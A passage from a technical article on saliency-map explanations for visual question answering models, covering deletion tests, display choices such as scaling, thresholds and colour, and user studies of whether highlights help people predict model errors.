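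Changing the question is a similar test that requires no editing. If the second mug stands by the window, the question "What colour is the mug next to the window?" should move the highlight from A to C, while the answer stays "red". A highlight that stays on A suggests that the model did not use the relation in either question. This comparison works only with methods whose highlights depend on the question, and only if each highlight passes its own deletion test.

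How much a highlight reveals also depends on the answer. Suppose a model is asked "What phone number is on the van?" and correctly returns ten digits. There are ten billion possible ten-digit strings, so a lucky guess or a general language prior is very unlikely to explain the answer. If the model also fails when the painted digits are removed, and succeeds when shown only that region, it almost certainly read the digits there. The main alternative is that it recognised a company name beside them and recalled the number from its training data. Changing one digit in the photograph would distinguish the two, because a model that reads the digits should return the new one.

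A "yes" to "Is the mug left of the laptop?" does not support any particular account of the model's reasoning. A guess would be right half the time, and many procedures that depend on the same two objects would give the same answer. For questions like this, most of the evidence about reasoning has to come from rearranging the objects and checking whether the answer changes too.

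## Showing highlights to users

People who use a VQA model usually see a highlight as a coloured overlay on the photograph, without the scores behind it or the result of any deletion test. Several choices in the plotting code affect the overlay and can change what a viewer concludes, even when the model and the scores stay the same.

### Scaling, thresholds and colour

Most plotting code scales each map to its own maximum, so a weak map looks as strong as any other. Take the leave-one-out scores for the mug question, and suppose that someone also asks "What are mugs used for?" about the same photograph. The model answers "drinking" almost entirely from its language prior, so covering parts of the image hardly changes the score:

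| Region | Score, colour question | Score, use question | Brightness, colour question, own maximum | Brightness, use question, own maximum | Brightness, use question, shared maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the mug | 0.10 | 0.0040 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| B, the laptop | 0.05 | 0.0020 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| C, the second mug | 0.02 | 0.0008 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| D, the window | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

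When each map has its own scale, the two questions get identical pictures, even though the scores for the use question are 25 times smaller. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends one scale for a whole set of maps, set by the 99th percentile of their values so that a few extreme pixels don't determine it. On a shared scale, the map for the use question is almost blank, which correctly reflects its low scores. A shared scale doesn't help with attention weights that always sum to one over the regions.

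A threshold turns a graded map into a mask or a box. To draw boxes, Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15% of the map's maximum and boxed the largest connected area. For the colour question, that cut-off is 0.015, which keeps both mugs and the laptop. The box would leave out the second mug if its area isn't connected to the others. A cut-off at 75% of the maximum keeps only A.

Smoothing removes speckles but also spreads high scores over their surroundings. The plotting code in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) separates the pixels above 75% of the maximum from the rest, blurs the high ones, rescales each group separately, and adds the two with weights of 0.8 for the high group and 0.2 for the rest. A pixel just below the cut-off and far from any high pixels ends up at about 0.2 or less, while the brightest smoothed area always reaches at least 0.8.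 The resulting picture is clear, but it doesn't show the relative size of the scores.

The popular colour scale "jet" runs from blue for unimportant pixels through green to red for important ones. According to *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), its colours can interfere with those of the photograph, and the unimportant regions stay visible and can distract the viewer. The interference is a particular problem for questions about colour, since a red overlay makes it hard to check whether the mug is red. The study also used a display that blurs the unimportant regions, but blurring could hide the second mug, which a viewer needs to see to understand why the answer is hard to explain. *FM-G-CAM* (2023) prefers "viridis", which runs from dark purple to bright yellow, because the many colours of jet can confuse people, but it presents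 this as an opinion, not a test result.

Negative scores need their own colour. In an earlier variation of the example, the desk also held a blue mug with a score of −0.06, because removing it made "red" more likely. If the code sets negative scores to zero, as Grad-CAM does, the blue mug looks as irrelevant as the window. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* uses two other displays. One shows absolute values, which would make the blue mug look like stronger support for "red" than the laptop. The other uses different colours for positive and negative scores, which avoids both errors. Blue and orange work better than red and green, which many colour-blind people can't tell apart.

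*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) tested how display choices affect viewers. Participants saw Grad-CAM maps as masks, contour lines or heatmaps, with varying ranges of scores, and judged whether each map matched an object in the photograph. The type of display significantly affected their judgements. They were also more likely to accept maps that covered too much than maps that covered too little, and more likely to accept maps with mostly very high or very low values. A developer could therefore probably make a highlight more convincing by enlarging it or increasing its contrast, without making it more faithful.

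### Grad-CAM's tests with people

Selvaraju's group ran two user studies with image classifiers. Both used Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the coarse Grad-CAM map by the more detailed Guided Backpropagation map. The studies therefore don't directly test the plain heatmaps that most people now call Grad-CAM.

In the first study, 43 crowdworkers saw visualisations for photographs that contained exactly two categories of object, and had to say which category each visualisation depicted. The study covered 90 pairs of an image and a category, with nine ratings each. Workers were right in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation alone. Adding Grad-CAM to Deconvolution, another method that produces detailed maps, raised accuracy from 53.33% to 61.23%. Grad-CAM made the maps more specific to a category, but workers still chose wrongly in nearly 39% of cases, when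 guessing would be wrong about half the time.

In the other study, which was about trust, Selvaraju and colleagues compared VGG-16 with a less accurate classifier, AlexNet, on images that both had classified correctly. They showed 54 workers a visualisation from each model and asked which model seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 (favouring AlexNet) to +2 (favouring VGG-16). The average rating was +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and +1.00 with Guided Backpropagation.

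The workers identified the better model, but they could already do so with the older method. The study compared only one pair of models, so VGG-16's maps may simply have looked cleaner. More importantly for VQA, it used only correct predictions, so it can't show whether a highlight helps people notice a wrong answer.

A third example shows how developers can use highlights to diagnose a model's errors. A classifier trained to distinguish doctors from nurses reached only 82% accuracy on a balanced test set, and its Grad-CAM maps often fell on faces and hairstyles. The team then found that 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they retrained the classifier with more female doctors and male nurses but the same number of images, accuracy rose to 90%, which was evidence that it had been relying on gender, as the maps suggested.

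### Predicting what a VQA model will do

If a highlight helps people understand a model, they should become better at predicting its behaviour. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 280 crowdworkers, who gave 28,000 responses about the Hierarchical Co-Attention model. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer a question correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. Each worker judged 50 images in a training phase and 50 in a test phase, all with the same question, such as "What color is the umbrella?"

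Some groups also saw an explanation before they responded. This was an attention map, a Grad-CAM map for the model's top answer, or a bar chart of its confidence in its top five answers, without the answers themselves. None of these made a statistically significant difference, whether workers saw them in both phases, only in training or only in the test.

Telling workers after each training image what the model had done helped much more. With this feedback, their accuracy at predicting the model's failures rose about 13 percentage points from 62.66%, and their accuracy at predicting its exact answer rose from 21.27% to 51.11%. Workers learned, for example, that the model usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" and counted people badly.

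The overlapping confidence intervals don't rule out a small benefit from the maps. The maps also contained some information about failures, because a small neural network given the maps and the question predicted failures with 73.14% accuracy, compared with 65% for one given ordinary image features instead of the maps. People may not have known how to use that information. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that when they tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

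Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) reported more positive results in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*. They divided 90 participants into six groups of 15 and asked them to predict whether a VQA model would answer correctly, over 10,513 trials in total. A control group saw no explanations. The other groups saw attention maps, attention over whole objects, attention maps they could edit, boxes combined with object relations and text, or all of these. Participants saw the model's answer after each prediction.

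Participants who saw explanations were more accurate overall, but the difference was significant only when the model was wrong (p < 0.0001, compared with p = 0.061 when it was right). Each person completed dozens or hundreds of trials, so these p-values are probably too small if the test treated every trial as independent. Some explanations also used human annotations of the photograph, so their benefit can't all come from information about the model.

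Participants' ratings were a poor guide to whether an explanation helped. Explanations rated as more helpful were associated with better predictions when the model was right, but with worse predictions when it was wrong. Surveying users only on whether they like a highlight could therefore favour the most misleading ones.

Participants in the group with editable maps drew a new attention map after seeing the answer. The system multiplied the image features by the new map and answered again, so participants could see whether moving the attention changed the answer. This group was more confident than the other groups but less accurate. Alipour and colleagues suggest that several rounds of editing might work better than one.

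### The right region beside a wrong answer

Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, offer an explanation for why attention maps help so little. Users who saw a photograph, a question and an attention map were more likely to expect a correct answer when the map covered the relevant region. But in the VQA model the researchers tested, the maps' average rank correlation with human attention was almost the same for correct answers (0.32) as for wrong ones (0.31). For example, when asked "What kind of truck is this?" about a dump truck, the model answered "pickup" even though the map covered the truck.

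Their remedy is a second heatmap, the error map, which marks the regions where the model is prone to err. They trained a separate network to predict whether the VQA model would fail, using the image, the question, the model's attention weights and its answer scores, and then applied Grad-CAM to that network's "failure" output. If both heatmaps highlight the truck, the user should suspect that the model looked at the truck but misidentified it. The error maps correlated with human attention at 0.28 when the model was wrong and 0.209 when it was right, a larger gap than for the ordinary attention maps.

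Separate groups of workers then predicted whether the model would answer correctly, with five workers for each question. The error maps came with one of two new attention maps. One came from the single attention head whose match with human attention best separated correct from wrong answers. The other came from a network trained to imitate human attention.

| What users saw | Accuracy, all questions | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
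|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 57.18% | 64.02% | 49.31% |
| Ordinary attention map | 56.87% | 63.16% | 49.56% |
| Selected attention head and error map | 60.00% | 59.53% | 60.42% |
| Imitated human attention and error map | 60.13% | 65.21% | 55.06% |

Ordinary attention maps made no real difference. With the selected head and the error map, users recognised 11 percentage points more of the failures, but they also doubted more of the correct answers, so their overall accuracy rose by less than 3 points. The imitated attention with the error map gave about the same overall gain without making users doubt more of the correct answers. Ray and colleagues report a 30% improvement in their abstract, which doesn't match these figures.

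No group saw the error map alone or the new attention maps alone, so the study can't separate their effects. The failure-predicting network was about 70% accurate. If it was as accurate on the user study's questions, a warning that the answer is probably wrong would have helped users more than the maps did.

Ray and colleagues say they measured helpfulness, not faithfulness. An error map explains the network that predicts failures, and the imitated attention shows where people would look. They also describe a deliberately uninformative design, which puts a bright spot in the centre when the network predicts success and random spots otherwise. This design scored 14.51 on their automatic measure of helpfulness, while the error maps scored 4.93, so a display can evidently help people judge an answer without showing anything about how the model produced it.

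### Studies with current models

No user study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested heatmaps added to a general-purpose VLM such as Qwen3-VL. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) tests whether quality scores for a VLM's explanations help people judge its answers, but its participants couldn't see the image, so it doesn't test highlights.

*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) presents CoExVQA, a model that answers questions about scanned documents. It predicts a box around the answer, crops the page to that box, and generates the answer from the crop alone. In a study with 17 participants and 204 examples, participants correctly recognized 88% of the model's right answers as right and 91% of its wrong answers as wrong. When they saw only the visual explanations, they could work out the correct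 answer in 88% of the cases where the model had been right and 15% of those where it had been wrong.

These results are much better than those for attention maps, and CoExVQA's design is a likely reason. A misplaced box usually leads to a wrong answer. On the DocVQA benchmark, the predicted boxes covered on average 70% of the true answer region when the model was right and 13% when it was wrong. People can also read the text in the box and compare it with the answer, whereas participants in the three earlier VQA studies had to predict the model's behaviour before seeing its answer. The main results include no comparison with people who saw only the document and the answer, so it isn't clear how much the box helped.

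Restricting the model to the crop also made its answers worse. On DocVQA, it scored 0.43 for how closely its answers matched the correct text, compared with 0.77 for the model it was built on, which also processed images at a higher resolution.

### A caption for the mug example

Since viewers tend to take a highlight on the right object as a sign of a right answer, the caption should report how removing that object affected the model's answer. It should also give the colour scale and, for a VLM's attention map, the layers, heads and text position that the map comes from. No study has tested whether such a caption improves people's judgement. The results on feedback suggest that examples of the model's past successes and failures would also help.

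For the mug example, suppose that the experimenter has also covered 20 random areas of the same size as mug A. A caption for the attention map could then read:

> The model answered "red" with a probability of 0.80. The colours show attention weights on a fixed scale from 0 to 1. The highest weight, 0.45, is on the mug next to the laptop. This map would look the same for any other answer. Covering that mug with grey lowered the probability of "red" to 0.70, and the model still answered "red". Covering each of 20 random areas of the same size lowered the probability by 0.02 on average and 0.04 at most. Covering both red mugs lowered it to 0.20, so the other mug can also support the answer. These tests did not cover other ways of hiding the mugs or check whether the model used the laptop to choose between them.
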